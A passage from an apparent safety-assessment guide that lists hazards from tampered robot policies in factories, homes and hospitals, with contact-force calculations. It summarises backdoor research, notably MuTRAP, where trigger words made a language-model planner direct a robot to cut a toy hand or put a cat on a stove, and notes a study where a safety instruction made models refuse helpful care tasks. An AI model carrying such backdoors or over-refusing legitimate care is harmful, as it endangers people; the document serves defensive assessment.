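If the bench arm hands over a part every 30 seconds, the worker sees 960 handovers in an eight-hour shift and 5,760 in six shifts. If all of them go well, the worker can be 95% confident that random failures affect fewer than about one handover in 1,900, and can reasonably watch the gripper less closely. But if a backdoor's trigger has not appeared in those handovers, they are no evidence against the backdoor, and the worker is now less careful but no safer from an attack.

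Psychologists call this loss of vigilance complacency. The evidence for it among people who work beside robot arms is mostly indirect. *Working safely with collaborative robots* (Amin, Cockburn and colleagues, 2022), which draws on a literature review and interviews with people who make, supply, use or study such robots, lists lack of focus as a physical risk and lack of trust as a psychological one. Too little trust is the opposite problem from complacency, but a factory can have both if new workers are tense and experienced ones are inattentive. After the 2023 death in South Korea, Quartz reported public concern that robots give people nearby a false sense of security, though this isn't evidence of how workers behave.

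The Korean accidents come closer to showing complacency. Lee and colleagues attribute 148 of the 369 to people entering dangerous places or touching dangerous parts, and they link repetitive work to correcting errors without fully stopping the robot. Complacency could explain this, but they also blame tight deadlines, and it is hard to tell from an accident report whether a worker trusted the robot or was in a hurry. A direct test would measure how closely workers watch the gripper after ten handovers and after several thousand, then introduce a harmless incorrect handover.

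Inexperience is also a risk. In Ohio, 98 claims came from temporary agency workers in manufacturing, and Suresh and colleagues note that such workers often lack training and familiarity with the workplace. Someone on their first day may watch a wrong handover without recognising that it is wrong. Until there is better evidence, the assessor should fill in the "noticed in time" column twice, once for an experienced worker who is looking elsewhere and once for a newcomer.

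### Harm that leaves the factory

An altered policy can also injure someone who has never been near the robot. An arm that assembles products could leave out a washer or under-tighten a screw, and the product might work for months before it fails. *Taxonomies for Reasoning About Cyber-physical Attacks in IoT-based Manufacturing Systems*, by Pan, White and colleagues, gives cars, jet engines and artificial heart valves as examples of products in which an altered part could threaten lives.

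The clearest demonstration of a sabotaged part comes from 3D printing. In *dr0wned* (2016), Belikovetsky, Yampolskiy and colleagues broke into a computer used for 3D printing and altered the design file for a drone's replacement propeller. The propeller broke in flight and the drone fell. According to *Detecting Cyber-Physical Attacks in Additive Manufacturing using Digital Audio Signing* (2017), the drone flew briefly before falling, and the only loss was the drone, worth about $1,000.

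The experiment shows that a sabotaged part can work at first and then fail in use, but not that a compromised manipulation policy could cause such a failure. A printer forms a part's material and can leave a hole inside it, whereas an arm usually handles parts that already exist. An arm could instead weaken the joints between parts, if its task includes gluing, welding or fastening, or pick an unsuitable part.

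Belikovetsky and colleagues distinguish a part too weak for its normal load from one that wears out early. The second kind is harder to catch because it can pass a full-load test on the day it leaves the factory, and more people are exposed the longer it goes unnoticed. If the bench worker fits each part into a product, 960 products have to be recalled after one shift of wrong parts.

### Why inspection may miss chosen defects

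Factories often inspect a sample of what they make. Suppose a plant checks one product in 50 and a random fault affects one in 200. Out of 10,000 products, the plant checks 200, and the chance that at least one of these is faulty is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. As production continues, inspectors will almost certainly find the fault.

That calculation assumes that faults are equally likely in checked and unchecked products, and that inspectors measure the faulty property. Someone who knows the inspection routine can make both assumptions false. If inspectors measure where a bracket sits but not how tightly its screws hold it, they could check every product and still miss the loose screws.

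Elhabashy (2018), in *Quality Control Tools for Cyber-Physical Security of Production Systems*, argues that attackers can design defects that ordinary quality control misses, and proposes adding randomness to inspection. If a plant inspects one in 50 products at random, each faulty product has a 2% chance of being checked, whatever the attacker knows. The chance that 100 faulty products all go unchecked is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. But a single faulty product goes unchecked 98% of the time, so random sampling is much better at limiting a large recall than at preventing one injury. Inspectors can also randomly vary which properties they measure.

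*Defending against product-oriented cyber-physical attacks on machining systems* is more optimistic about quality control, arguing that an attack on a part has physical effects that inspectors can look for. Inspectors can look for a misplaced bracket, but finding a joint that will wear out early may require testing it to destruction. Checking the process can be easier than checking the product. For example, the 2017 study of 3D printing proposes verifying a print by the sound of the printer. For an assembly robot, a plant could record the tightening torque of every safety-critical screw with an instrument that the policy does not control.

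## List the possible harms in a home

A home robot has no fixed task, so the hazard list has to start from the objects within its reach and the people who live among them. Its owner may ask it to clear the table one evening and look for a blanket the next, in rooms where people move things every day. In a factory, an assessor can instead go through the robot's task step by step because the steps stay the same.

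### What changes outside the factory

Nobody in a home has the job of supervising the robot. A visiting grandchild, unlike the bench worker, doesn't know what a correct handover looks like or how to stop the arm. Small children put things in their mouths and can't read warning labels. A frail person may be unable to step out of the way. Small children and frail people may also be alone with the robot. BMW added safety barriers and partitions for its humanoid pilot, according to Salvador. A kitchen has no such barriers, and the industrial robot standard doesn't cover household products.

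Ordinary mistakes also make tampering harder to notice. Figure's robots failed to complete 44% of their trials in unfamiliar homes, so an owner who finds the scissors on the sofa will probably blame the robot's limited ability. A wrong handover at the bench would at least seem odd, because nearly every handover there goes well.

### What robots do in homes in late 2026

No reliable count exists of the robots that handle objects in homes, and most available figures cover humanoids of every kind. Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, estimates that buyers installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025. Only a few thousand humanoids do actual work, by Zhou's estimate, and most of the rest are for entertainment, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). The working robots presumably include those in factories and warehouses, so the number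 doing housework was probably in the low thousands at most.

Production has grown quickly since then. Global Times' *PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that the Chinese company AgiBot shipped about 8,400 humanoids in the first half of 2026, or 44% of the world market, which implies about 19,000 shipped worldwide. PrimeBOT, which sells to consumers, delivered its first personal robot in October and had built 10,000 by November. But robots that have been built may not be in homes yet, and companion robots may never pick anything up. The founder of the robot maker Unitree expects commercial services to adopt robots faster than households.

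The clearest example of a robot meant for housework is NEO, a humanoid from the American company 1X. At first, it will do only basic chores by itself, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*. In 1X's videos, it carries a cup to the kitchen, waters a plant and puts dishes away. For unfamiliar jobs, the owner can let a 1X employee steer it remotely. 1X blocks cooking at first. Customers outside the United States must wait until at least 2027. Salvador does not treat the planned American deliveries as evidence of widespread use.

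An assessor should check whether a separate program enforces the block on cooking, because an altered planner or policy could otherwise ignore it.

### Ordinary objects as hazards

The table lists some household objects that an altered robot could make dangerous. The last column separates present risks from future ones, based on the chores 1X has shown or promised for NEO.

| Object | What the robot could do | Who could be hurt, and how | Possible during NEO's early chores? |
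|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen knife | Leave it among toys or on a low table | Child: cuts | Yes, if it puts cutlery away |
| Hot drink | Release the cup over someone's lap | Child or seated adult: scalds | Yes, if it carries full cups |
| Medicine | Put it within a child's reach, or throw it away | Child: poisoning; patient: missed doses | Yes, if it tidies shelves |
| Cleaning agent | Put the bottle among the drinks | Child or confused adult: poisoning or internal burns | Yes, if it tidies shelves |
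| Stove | Switch it on, or leave it on | Everyone in the home: burns and smoke | Not while the block on cooking works |

None of these actions requires unusual speed or force. Researchers have already altered policies so that robots take the wrong object and put objects in the wrong place, although mostly in simulation and never in an occupied home.

### The MuTRAP experiment

*MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel et al., 2025; presented at IROS 2026) is the most direct demonstration of how a compromised household robot could injure a person. Researchers at Binghamton University altered a robot's planner so that a request involving an apple ended with the robot cutting a plastic hand.

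The planner combined a general language model with a small set of additional numbers that adapt it to household tasks. The researchers altered only these numbers, so a company that checked the language model itself would have found nothing wrong. In Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous*, Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, says the attack is practical because many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one trained by a third party.

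The team tested seven small open models: GPT2-Large, GPT-J-6B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of DeepSeek-R1. Each learned to respond to two trigger words. When a request contained a trigger, the attack success rate was 97.3% to 100%. When it did not, 99.4% to 100% of plans were free of harmful steps. The study did not include proprietary models.

These success rates count steps rather than complete plans. The malicious plan had three steps (find the knife, grab the knife, cut the hand), each worth a third of a point, and the first two also belong in a harmless plan for slicing fruit. Even at the lowest rate, 97.3%, the planner left out only 2.7% of the steps, so at most 8.1% of plans were missing a step and at least 91.9% included all three.

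One planner learned two malicious plans, each with its own trigger. In one of them, the robot puts a cat on a stove and turns the stove on. Each plan had a success rate of 99.1%.

An owner would have had trouble noticing the alteration in everyday use. The researchers ran five of the planners on six simulated chores, such as reading a book and turning on a light, and the altered versions had average success rates 2 to 7 percentage points higher than the clean ones. Success on individual chores changed much more. With Llama-2-7B, it fell from 96.9% to 61.5% for working on a computer and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% for watching television. Neither a similar average nor a large change on one chore is therefore a reliable sign of whether a planner has a backdoor.

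An attack triggered by accident might be discovered, or might hurt someone the attacker didn't intend to hurt. When the team gave a planner ten triggers chosen by older methods, unrelated words set off the malicious plan in up to 71.6% of tests. With triggers chosen by the team's own method, this fell to 2.5%.

In the physical demonstration, the team used a UR5e arm on a wheeled Segway base, with a toy knife, toy fruit and a toy hand on a table. The request was "serve apple" followed by the made-up trigger word "herical" (the university's announcement, which Gadget published, gives the trigger as "CF"). The robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and moved it toward the toy hand. Al Nahian and colleagues don't report how many trials they ran or how hard the knife pressed, so the demonstration shows that a robot can carry out the plan, but not how reliably it would do so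 or how badly it would injure someone.

The alteration was in the planner, not the arm's movement policy. The arm carried out the planner's instructions, and "cut apple" differs from "cut hand" by one word. An assessor who knows which skills a robot has can pair each skill with every object and body part it might be applied to. Ten skills and 50 possible targets give 500 pairs, most of which are quick to dismiss. If the planner sends free-form instructions to a VLA, there is no complete list of skills, so the assessor has to test what the VLA will attempt.

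### Two harms without violence

A robot can hurt someone by tidying up, as well as by an obviously violent act such as cutting a hand. Suppose an older man keeps his heart tablets in a cardboard box on the kitchen table. An altered planner has the robot put the tablets in a box of packaging, and later has it take the packaging out to the bin. Throwing out the packaging is dangerous only because the robot put the tablets in it earlier. Popular Science describes a similar example from the Binghamton team's work on PROTEA, a system for checking plans.

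The man might think he had mislaid the tablets and miss several doses before replacing them. If the robot instead put them on a low shelf, a visiting child could swallow them within minutes. The same movement can cause different injuries to different people, so the assessor should list the man and the child separately. Unsafe food can be just as hard to notice. A robot could leave cooked chicken on the worktop all afternoon and put it back in the fridge before dinner, and the chicken would look the same as before.

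Leaving an appliance on requires even less of the attacker. A robot that heats soup has to turn on the stove, move the pan, serve the soup and turn off the stove. The attacker only needs to make the planner omit the last step. The robot still serves the soup as requested, so the run looks like a success. If a tea towel is touching the hot ring, a fire could start after the robot has gone to another room.

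Limits on the robot's movement don't reduce this risk, because the energy comes from the stove. The arm on the factory bench, carrying its 2 kg part at full speed, has 11 J of kinetic energy. A 2 kW ring gives off that much heat in about 6 milliseconds. This is a future risk for NEO, which is blocked from cooking, but it should be on the list for any robot that can turn a knob. The assessor should also note which appliances switch themselves off, since that protection doesn't depend on the robot.

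### When touching someone is the job

A robot that looks after a frail person will sometimes have to press, lift or hold them. *On the Dual-Use Dilemma in Physical Reasoning and Force* (Xie, Rice and Correll, 2025) examines how hard it is to separate this kind of contact from violence. The researchers showed images to three commercial vision-language models and asked each to plan the forces for a robot arm. Three of the tasks were helpful, such as massaging a neck, and three were harmful, such as strangling a person. The researchers had not altered the models, and no robot carried out the plans.

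The models produced forceful plans for 53% of the harmful requests and 50% of the helpful ones. Adding an instruction not to injure a human being reduced these shares to 19% and 38%. In a separate test of gripping force, harmful grips fell from 67% to 1.7% and helpful ones from 91% to 45%.

The instruction worked, but it also made the models refuse people who needed help, which can harm someone waiting to be helped out of bed. A care robot's hazard list therefore has to record how much force each task needs and who requested it, because contact with a person's neck or wrist isn't always a fault.

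### Humanoid weight and falls

A humanoid's weight is a hazard even when its hands are empty. NEO is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and has a soft body to make contact safer. The Unitree G1 EDU, the research version of a popular small humanoid, is 132 cm tall and weighs 35 kg, according to MIT. Popular Science reports that some humanoids weigh nearly 200 lb (91 kg).

If a robot's centre of mass is halfway up its height *h*, a fall releases about *mgh*/2, where *m* is its mass and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. That is about 250 J for NEO and 230 J for the G1 EDU, more than 20 times the energy of the moving bench arm. If the robot toppled like a rigid post, the top of its head would hit the floor at √(3*gh*), or about 7 m/s for NEO. Bending joints and padding would soften the impact, and a person would usually absorb only part of the energy. But a toddler sitting on the floor could be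 hit near the end of the fall, when the robot is moving fastest.

The usual response to danger is to stop the machine. A bench arm can stop and hold its position, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over. Popular Science reports that the German company Neura Robotics is designing humanoids to collapse on themselves instead of toppling. That should protect someone standing a metre away better than someone at the robot's feet.

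These harms can happen without an attacker. During an early press test, NEO nearly fell while closing a dishwasher under a person's remote control. Whether an altered policy could cause a fall depends on the robot's design. If separate software keeps the robot balanced, it may correct for a bad arm movement. SMARTmania reports that NEO's model, Redwood, controls walking and hand movements together, so altering it might affect both. The published backdoor experiments used arms on fixed or wheeled bases, so they don't show whether an altered policy could make a walking robot fall.

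### How a break-in differs from an altered policy

On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published UniBLEed, an account of how someone within Bluetooth range could take full control of a G1 EDU humanoid robot. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity agency INCIBE, rates the Bluetooth flaw as high severity and lists firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), one robot could pass the attack to another, although Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room.

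Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes Laflamme's warning that an intruder could turn off collision detection and other safety checks, and that a robot weighing about 90 lb (about 6 kg more than MIT's figure) could seriously hurt a child by running into the child. An altered policy can't turn off the safety checks.

The intruder and the altered policy also reach a home differently. The UniBLEed intruder had to get close to the target robot or to another robot that was already compromised. An altered policy can arrive with the robot, and the owner may see no sign of it. NEO's ear lights change colour when a 1X employee is steering, but they would show normal operation while an altered policy was acting.

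An intruder can also leave an altered policy on the robot. Laflamme says an intruder could replace or backdoor the G1's onboard AI models. Unitree closed part of the attack route in July and released firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the rest, though Laflamme has not checked it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). An update that keeps intruders out doesn't necessarily restore a model they have already changed, so the owner would also need a clean copy.

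Attackers might also compromise a robot through its firmware updates. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a record in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a weakness that could lead Unitree robots to accept firmware altered by an unauthorised person. The record covers all the company's products as of February 2026. At that time, there was no publicly known way to exploit the weakness without the owner noticing.

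The G1 EDU is mainly a research robot, so UniBLEed is more relevant to future home humanoids than to homes now. Robot vacuums are already common, and Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a flaw that let someone with one Shark vacuum's credentials control others through the cloud. The researcher who found it saw about 674,000 vacuums respond in a way linked to the command feature, but he took control only of a vacuum he had bought himself. SharkNinja has since fixed the flaw. A similar flaw in a humanoid could let an attacker make it pick up a knife, which a vacuum can't do.

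The assessor should therefore fill in the hazard list for a home humanoid twice, once for an altered policy and once for a break-in. The robot's working speed and force limits still count as protection in the first list. The second list should count only limits that the intruder can't change, such as the strength of the motors or a safety circuit that software can't switch off.

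## List the possible harms in a hospital

A hospital patient may be asleep, weak or attached to a drip, and the robot's job may be to support them or operate on them. The assessor should list hazards separately for robots that touch patients on purpose, robots that handle drugs, samples or instruments, and robots that only share corridors and wards with people. Staff may easily find an explanation for each harm, so the list also needs a column for what they would probably blame.

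| Work | What an altered policy could do | Possible harm | What staff might blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching patients: surgery | Cut a few millimetres from the right place | Bleeding, a damaged duct or nerve | A known complication |
| Touching patients: lifting or support | Let go while the patient is leaning on the arm | Fall, fracture | The patient moved |
| Touching patients: rehabilitation | Bend a healing joint too far | Torn tissue | A setback in recovery |
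| Handling: drugs | Pick up the wrong vial | Overdose or untreated illness | The illness itself |
| Handling: samples | Swap two patients' tubes | Wrong treatment for both | A labelling mistake |
| Handling: instruments | Put a used instrument on a clean tray | Infection | An ordinary surgical infection |
| Sharing corridors and wards | Hit someone or block a doorway | Fall, delayed emergency care | A navigation fault |

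For robots in corridors, the assessor can start with the collisions on the factory list and the falls on the home list, then adapt them to the people in a hospital. Someone with a walking frame, for example, can't jump aside. A robot that stops in a doorway can also cause harm without touching anyone, by delaying a resuscitation team.

### Why contact limits for workers are not enough

Feng and colleagues note that ISO/TS 15066, a specification for collaborative robots, lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can take. These limits suit healthy workers who can pull away after a robot accidentally bumps them. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) notes that safety methods for shared workspaces often aim to limit contact forces, keep people at a distance or stop the robot on contact. None of these aims fits a robot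 that must hold a patient in an uncomfortable position for several minutes.

MammoBot is a robot that supports patients with weak upper bodies during breast X-rays. Tests with a 50 kg mannequin showed that an arm would have to carry 8 to 14 kg, a force of about 80 to 140 N. An arm limited to 50 N, one of the thresholds in the industrial standard, could not provide that support.

The harm also depends on the patient's condition. A push that would bruise a worker's forearm could reopen a fresh wound. An anaesthetised patient can't complain, and someone with a spinal injury may not feel the pressure. Force limits are still useful, but clinicians have to set them for the task and the patient. In surgery, even a well-chosen force limit does little to keep the blade in the right place.

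### The mammography hazard analysis

MammoBot is a research prototype that uses two Franka arms to hold the patient during an X-ray, which radiographers can't do themselves because of the radiation. A thermal camera tracks the patient's posture, the software plans a path for the arms, and the radiographer approves it. The published design does not use a single learned policy to turn camera images into movement, but a policy that did the same job would pose much the same hazards.

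The team first drew the whole procedure as a flow diagram, with help from radiographers, roboticists and the Spinal Injuries Association, a British charity. It then applied SHARD, a version of HAZOP for computer systems, to each step. SHARD has five guide words: omission (the action doesn't happen), commission (it happens when it shouldn't), early, late and value (it happens with the wrong numbers). Finally, the team used STPA to find unsafe actions by the people involved, treating the radiographer and the patient separately.

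The SHARD table contains 77 deviations, and the team rated 33 of them as high hazards. The STPA table adds 35 unsafe human actions, 19 of them rated high, and seven general errors such as trusting the automation too much. Many of the hazards come from bad timing or misunderstanding while every component works as intended. For example, the robot could let go while the patient still needs support, or the radiographer could take the X-ray before the patient is still.

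Stefanakos and colleagues responded by tightening all 19 original requirements and adding eight. The robot may not move until the system has confirmed that the posture is valid and the patient is ready. After any interruption, the system must check both again. No single action by a user can start a movement, take an X-ray or release the patient. At least one way of stopping the robot must work independently of the operator's screen.

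The ratings are expert judgements about a planned procedure, and nobody has yet tested the measures in a clinic. The listed causes are faults, mistakes and misunderstandings, so an assessor concerned with tampering has to go through the table again for harms that tampering could cause.

### What changes if the cause is deliberate

The table already rates early release as a high hazard. The proposed protection is to release the patient only when the posture is stable and the movement is complete. This protects against timing errors, but if an altered model also assesses stability, it can classify an unstable posture as stable and allow the release. The wrist sensors are a better check, because an arm still carrying 10 kg is probably still holding someone up.

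The table lists the opposite failure, in which the arms don't let go, as only an "annoyance". This is reasonable for a rare fault with a radiographer nearby. But a trigger could keep the arms rigid when the patient has fainted and staff need to reach her, so the assessor should rate this failure higher.

A missed request to stop changes even more. Suppose the robot makes a harmful movement in one session in 1,000, and speech recognition misses one "stop" in 50. If the failures are independent, they coincide in one session in 50,000. If a single altered model both moves the arms and interprets speech, one trigger can cause both failures every time it appears. A separate stop button would still work, but a patient whose arms the robot is holding may be unable to reach it. (Stopping can itself be dangerous if the arms then go limp.)

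Wrong values are the hardest to catch. Checks for implausible numbers will reject an arm position 20 cm off, but an attacker can choose an error that looks plausible. MammoBot's requirements allow the patient's posture to be up to 5 mm from its target. If a small shift leaves some tissue out of the image and the image otherwise looks good, nobody will repeat the scan. The patient would normally return for screening three years later, and a tumour in the missed tissue could grow until then.

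### Experiments on surgeon-controlled robots

Researchers have been attacking surgical robots in laboratories for more than a decade. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) interfered with the connection between an operator's console and RAVEN II, a research robot with two surgical arms. When students used the robot to move rubber blocks between pegs, delaying the signals made the task take about five times as long on average. In an operation, such a delay would keep the patient under anaesthetic for longer. The team could also take control away from the operator, or trigger the emergency stop so often that surgery would have been impossible.

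When the researchers attacked by altering the students' commands, even reversing the arms' movements, the students adapted within 1 to 1.5 s and finished the task. Random combinations of changes were harder, and some students dropped blocks or moved the arms out of the permitted area.

*Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack that was too fast for anyone to adapt to. The researchers changed the RAVEN II robot's motor commands after its software had checked them, and the arms jumped a few millimetres within a few milliseconds. In a few cases the jump broke the robot's cables. The tests involved no patients or tissue, but the researchers warn that such a jump could tear or perforate tissue inside a body.

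Both teams attacked the network or the controller, since RAVEN II had no learned policy to alter. The results still help with the hazard list because they show how much depends on the surgeon. A surgeon who is steering can feel that something is wrong and correct it, at least if the change is slow enough, but has to notice the problem by watching when a policy steers.

### Learned policies in surgery

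*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgeons still control the da Vinci robots in operating theatres and that learned policies are not yet in clinical use. Research is moving quickly, though. *SurgVIL* (2026) reports that earlier autonomous systems often relied on specialised sensors and planning, whereas the newer SRT and SRT-H learned from demonstrations on da Vinci hardware. In 2025, SRT-H performed a long phase of gallbladder removal by itself on tissue outside a living body.

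A learned policy has since operated on live animals. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, recorded a surgeon's hand-held instruments during 849 demonstrations on four rabbits. The policy trained on these recordings then controlled two Franka arms and removed the appendix in three of four other rabbits. With so few animals, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The surgeon supervised and supplied the policy with the current phase of the operation, because the phase-recognition software had failed with the camera in use.

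The policy could also request the electric current that cuts tissue. Yee and colleagues required five conditions before the current would flow: a strong enough request, two requests in a row, a closed jaw on the cutting instrument, an armed system and an operator's permission. These are sensible precautions against a stray command, but an altered policy could meet the first three by itself, so only the last two are independent of it. Those two control only whether the robot may cut, so the surgeon still has to check that it is cutting in the right place.

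Some policies only assist a surgeon. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an arm to grab, pull and release the thread while a surgeon sews. With π0, the surgeon and arm completed 92% of stitches in a live trial. A compromised policy could tear tissue by pulling too hard or leave a stitch loose by letting go early. Neither fault would stand out, because about one stitch in twelve fails anyway.

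Training data for these policies comes from a growing number of sources. *SurgVIL* uses open-source surgical videos, and Yee and colleagues have released their recordings for others to train on. Each shared dataset gives an outsider another chance to tamper, although none of these studies reports any tampering.

### Tampering with a learned surgical policy

Jin and colleagues describe their study as the first of such attacks on learned surgical policies. They used adversarial inputs, not backdoors, making subtle changes to the camera images. The robot, a research version of the da Vinci, worked on artificial tissue. It had to pick up a piece of foam standing in for dead tissue, or push a needle through the edges of a wound. Across 620 trials, the attacks reduced the success rate by an average of 61%.

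The failures included a gripper that overshot its target, a needle that went through only one side of the wound, and needles that snapped. Pushing the arm in a chosen direction was harder, and two of the three methods barely worked for this. The attacker had full access to the policy, which would be difficult to get in a hospital. Even without an attack, the policies completed the needle task in only five to seven of ten trials.

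For an assessor, the most useful result is how long observers took to notice an attack. Nine students watched recordings of the foam task and pressed a key when they noticed something odd. On average, this took between 1.8 and 6.3 s, depending on the attack, and the gripper strayed 12 to 43 mm from its proper path. The 1.8 s time was short partly because that attack slowed down the video. A backdoor wouldn't do that, so the slower times of 5.2 and 6.3 s are probably a better guide. Surgeons might notice sooner than students, but they might also be less alert after a hundred uneventful operations.

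No published experiment appears to have tested a backdoor in a surgical policy. Some surgical policies use designs, including ACT and π0, that researchers have backdoored in other settings. A backdoor would therefore plausibly work in surgery, but how precisely it could control a cut is unknown.

### Errors too small to notice

A surgical robot can cause serious harm with a movement too small to matter on a factory bench. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) take 1 mm as the largest acceptable error at the instrument's tip. They added simulated errors to recordings of the robot's normal operation and measured how small an error a learned detector could distinguish from ordinary movement. The detector could pick out a sudden shift of 0.14 mm in the reported position, but it missed gradual shifts until they reached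 1.30 mm, which is over the limit.

Those figures make the detector look better than it would be in an operating theatre. The detector makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so even a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would interrupt the surgeon about 16 times an hour. With the false-alarm rate fixed in advance, no setting was workable for any of the errors tested. Ordinary wear also complicates detection. Over six hours with a 500 g load, one joint's reported position drifted by 0.8° without an attack.

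An altered policy would probably be harder to detect than any of these errors. The detector checks whether the arm's movement matches its commands and the effort of its motors. If the policy commands a cut in the wrong place, the arm moves there accurately and the readings all match. To catch the error, someone has to compare the cut with the patient's anatomy.

### Harm that appears later

Other harms start far from the patient. If a laboratory robot swaps two tissue samples, one person may have surgery for a cancer they don't have, while the person with cancer goes untreated. Li and colleagues produced this kind of misplacement on a physical arm. Barcodes help only if something scans them at the right moment. If the robot scans a tube and then puts it in the wrong slot, the computer's record won't show the mistake.

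A wrong dose can be just as hard to see. Suppose two vials look alike, but one contains 1 mg of a drug per millilitre and the other 10 mg. A robot that draws 2 ml from the wrong vial prepares 20 mg instead of 2 mg. Weighing the syringe won't reveal the mistake because the volume is right. If a seriously ill patient gets worse after the dose, the doctors may attribute it to the illness and not look for another cause.

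Harm from a contaminated instrument may take days to appear, and some patients get infections after surgery anyway. Suppose 2% of a hospital's surgical patients normally do, or about four in 200 operations. If an altered robot doubled the rate, there would be about eight, but a hospital with no tampering would see eight or more about one time in 20. It could therefore take a long time to detect the tampering from infection counts alone. Recording which tray each instrument came from would let investigators see whether the infected patients had anything in common.

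Surgeons can see a misplaced cut at once but may not know its cause. Damage to the bile duct, for example, is a known complication of gallbladder removal with or without a robot. Alemzadeh and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration has received reports of torn tissue and bleeding after accidental robot malfunctions and human errors. They argue that tampering could cause similar injuries without anyone recognising it as deliberate. People reviewing the operation might conclude that the surgeon should have intervened sooner.

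To check for tampering, investigators would have to compare the hospital's policy with a clean copy. The hospital therefore has to keep the camera images, the robot's commands and the exact policy from the day of the operation. Some policies produce slightly different outputs each time, so the comparison has to be repeated. If both versions usually place the cut too close to the duct, the cause is more likely to be a weakness in the policy or unusual anatomy. If only the hospital's version does so repeatedly, tampering becomes a serious possibility, although a faulty update could produce the same result.

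## Estimate how badly a person could be hurt

For each harm on the list, the assessor estimates how serious the injury would be if it happened, leaving its likelihood until later. Collisions and trapping are the best-studied harms. Engineers can calculate the force of a blow from the arm's speed and mass, then compare it with published limits for 29 points on the body. Cuts, burns and falling parts have no such limits, so the assessor grades them by judgement.

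### Types of contact and how to measure them

In a transient contact, the robot hits a body part that can move away, such as a hand in mid-air. In a quasi-static contact, the robot traps the body part against something fixed, such as the bench, and keeps pressing. People tolerate a brief load better than a lasting one, so ISO/TS 15066 allows about twice the load in a transient contact. For the back of the hand, *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) gives the limits as 280 N during the first half second and 140 N after that.

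The specification limits both force and pressure, and a contact must stay within both limits. Force is the total push, and pressure is that push divided by the area of contact. The tip of a screwdriver does more damage than a flat plate pushing equally hard because it concentrates the force on a smaller area.

Some contacts are hard to classify as quasi-static or transient. Suppose the arm strikes a hand resting on the bench and springs back after a tenth of a second. The contact seems quasi-static because the hand couldn't move away, but transient because the load was brief. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that ISO/TS 15066 defines the terms in one place by whether the body part can move, and in another by duration as well. Guidance from TÜV Austria, a testing company, counts a contact of up to half a second as transient if the person can withdraw afterwards. In the bench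 example, the choice of definition can determine whether a dangerous blow passes the assessment.

### The contact model

The specification treats the arm and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, where the spring represents soft tissue. The peak force is

*F* = *v*√(*μk*), with *μ* = 1/(1/*m*ₕ + 1/*m*ᵣ) and *m*ᵣ = *M*/2 + *m*ₗ

- *F* is the peak force, in newtons.
- *v* is the speed of the arm relative to the body part, in metres per second.
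- *k* is the stiffness of the body part, in newtons per metre.
- *m*ₕ is the effective mass of the body part, meaning the mass that resists the blow.
- *m*ᵣ is the effective mass of the robot, calculated from the total mass of its moving parts, *M*, and its payload, *m*ₗ.
- *μ*, the reduced mass, combines the two effective masses and is always smaller than either.

*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) derives the formula. The arm compresses the tissue and pushes the body part along until both move at the same speed. At that moment, compression and force are greatest. Conservation of momentum gives the shared speed as *m*ᵣ*v*/(*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ). The kinetic energy lost by then, ½*μv*², has gone into the tissue. A spring under force *F* stores *F*²/2*k*, and setting the two energies equal gives the formula.

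The effective mass of a body part can differ from its actual mass. A man's forearm weighs about 1.4 kg, but the specification uses 2 kg because part of the upper arm moves with it. For the thigh it uses 75 kg, the weight of the whole body, because a standing person can't pull a leg away.

The bench arm has 20 kg of moving mass and carries a 2 kg part, so *m*ᵣ is 12 kg. The table shows the results at the arm's full speed of 1.0 m/s. Kirschner and colleagues give the hand's mass and stiffness, and *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) gives the values for the face. The specification gives the chest a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25 N/mm. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) lists the quasi-static force limits, which are 140 N for both the hand and the chest.

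| Contact | *m*ₕ | *k* | Calculated force | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand, free to move | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 207 N | 280 N (transient) |
| Chest, free to move | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 480 N | 280 N (transient) |
| Face, free to move | 4.4 kg | 75 N/mm | 491 N | 65 N (quasi-static) |
| Hand, against the bench | Cannot move | 75 N/mm | 949 N | 140 N (quasi-static) |

The free hand stays within its limit because it is light and the arm knocks it aside. Its tissue absorbs only about 0.3 J, compared with 4.6 J for the chest. The arm would have to slow to 0.58 m/s to stay within the chest limit. The force on the face would be nearly four times the limit even if the assessor doubled that limit to allow for a brief contact.

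The last row shows why the definitions matter. Zanella and colleagues note that the specification has no separate formula for a trapped body part, and they recommend treating the body part as infinitely heavy, so that *μ* equals *m*ᵣ. The force on the hand is then more than four times what it would be with the hand's ordinary mass. An assessor who calls the same blow transient and uses the ordinary mass gets 207 N, and the robot passes. The infinite mass is the safer choice because a hand trapped on a bench can't move out of the way.

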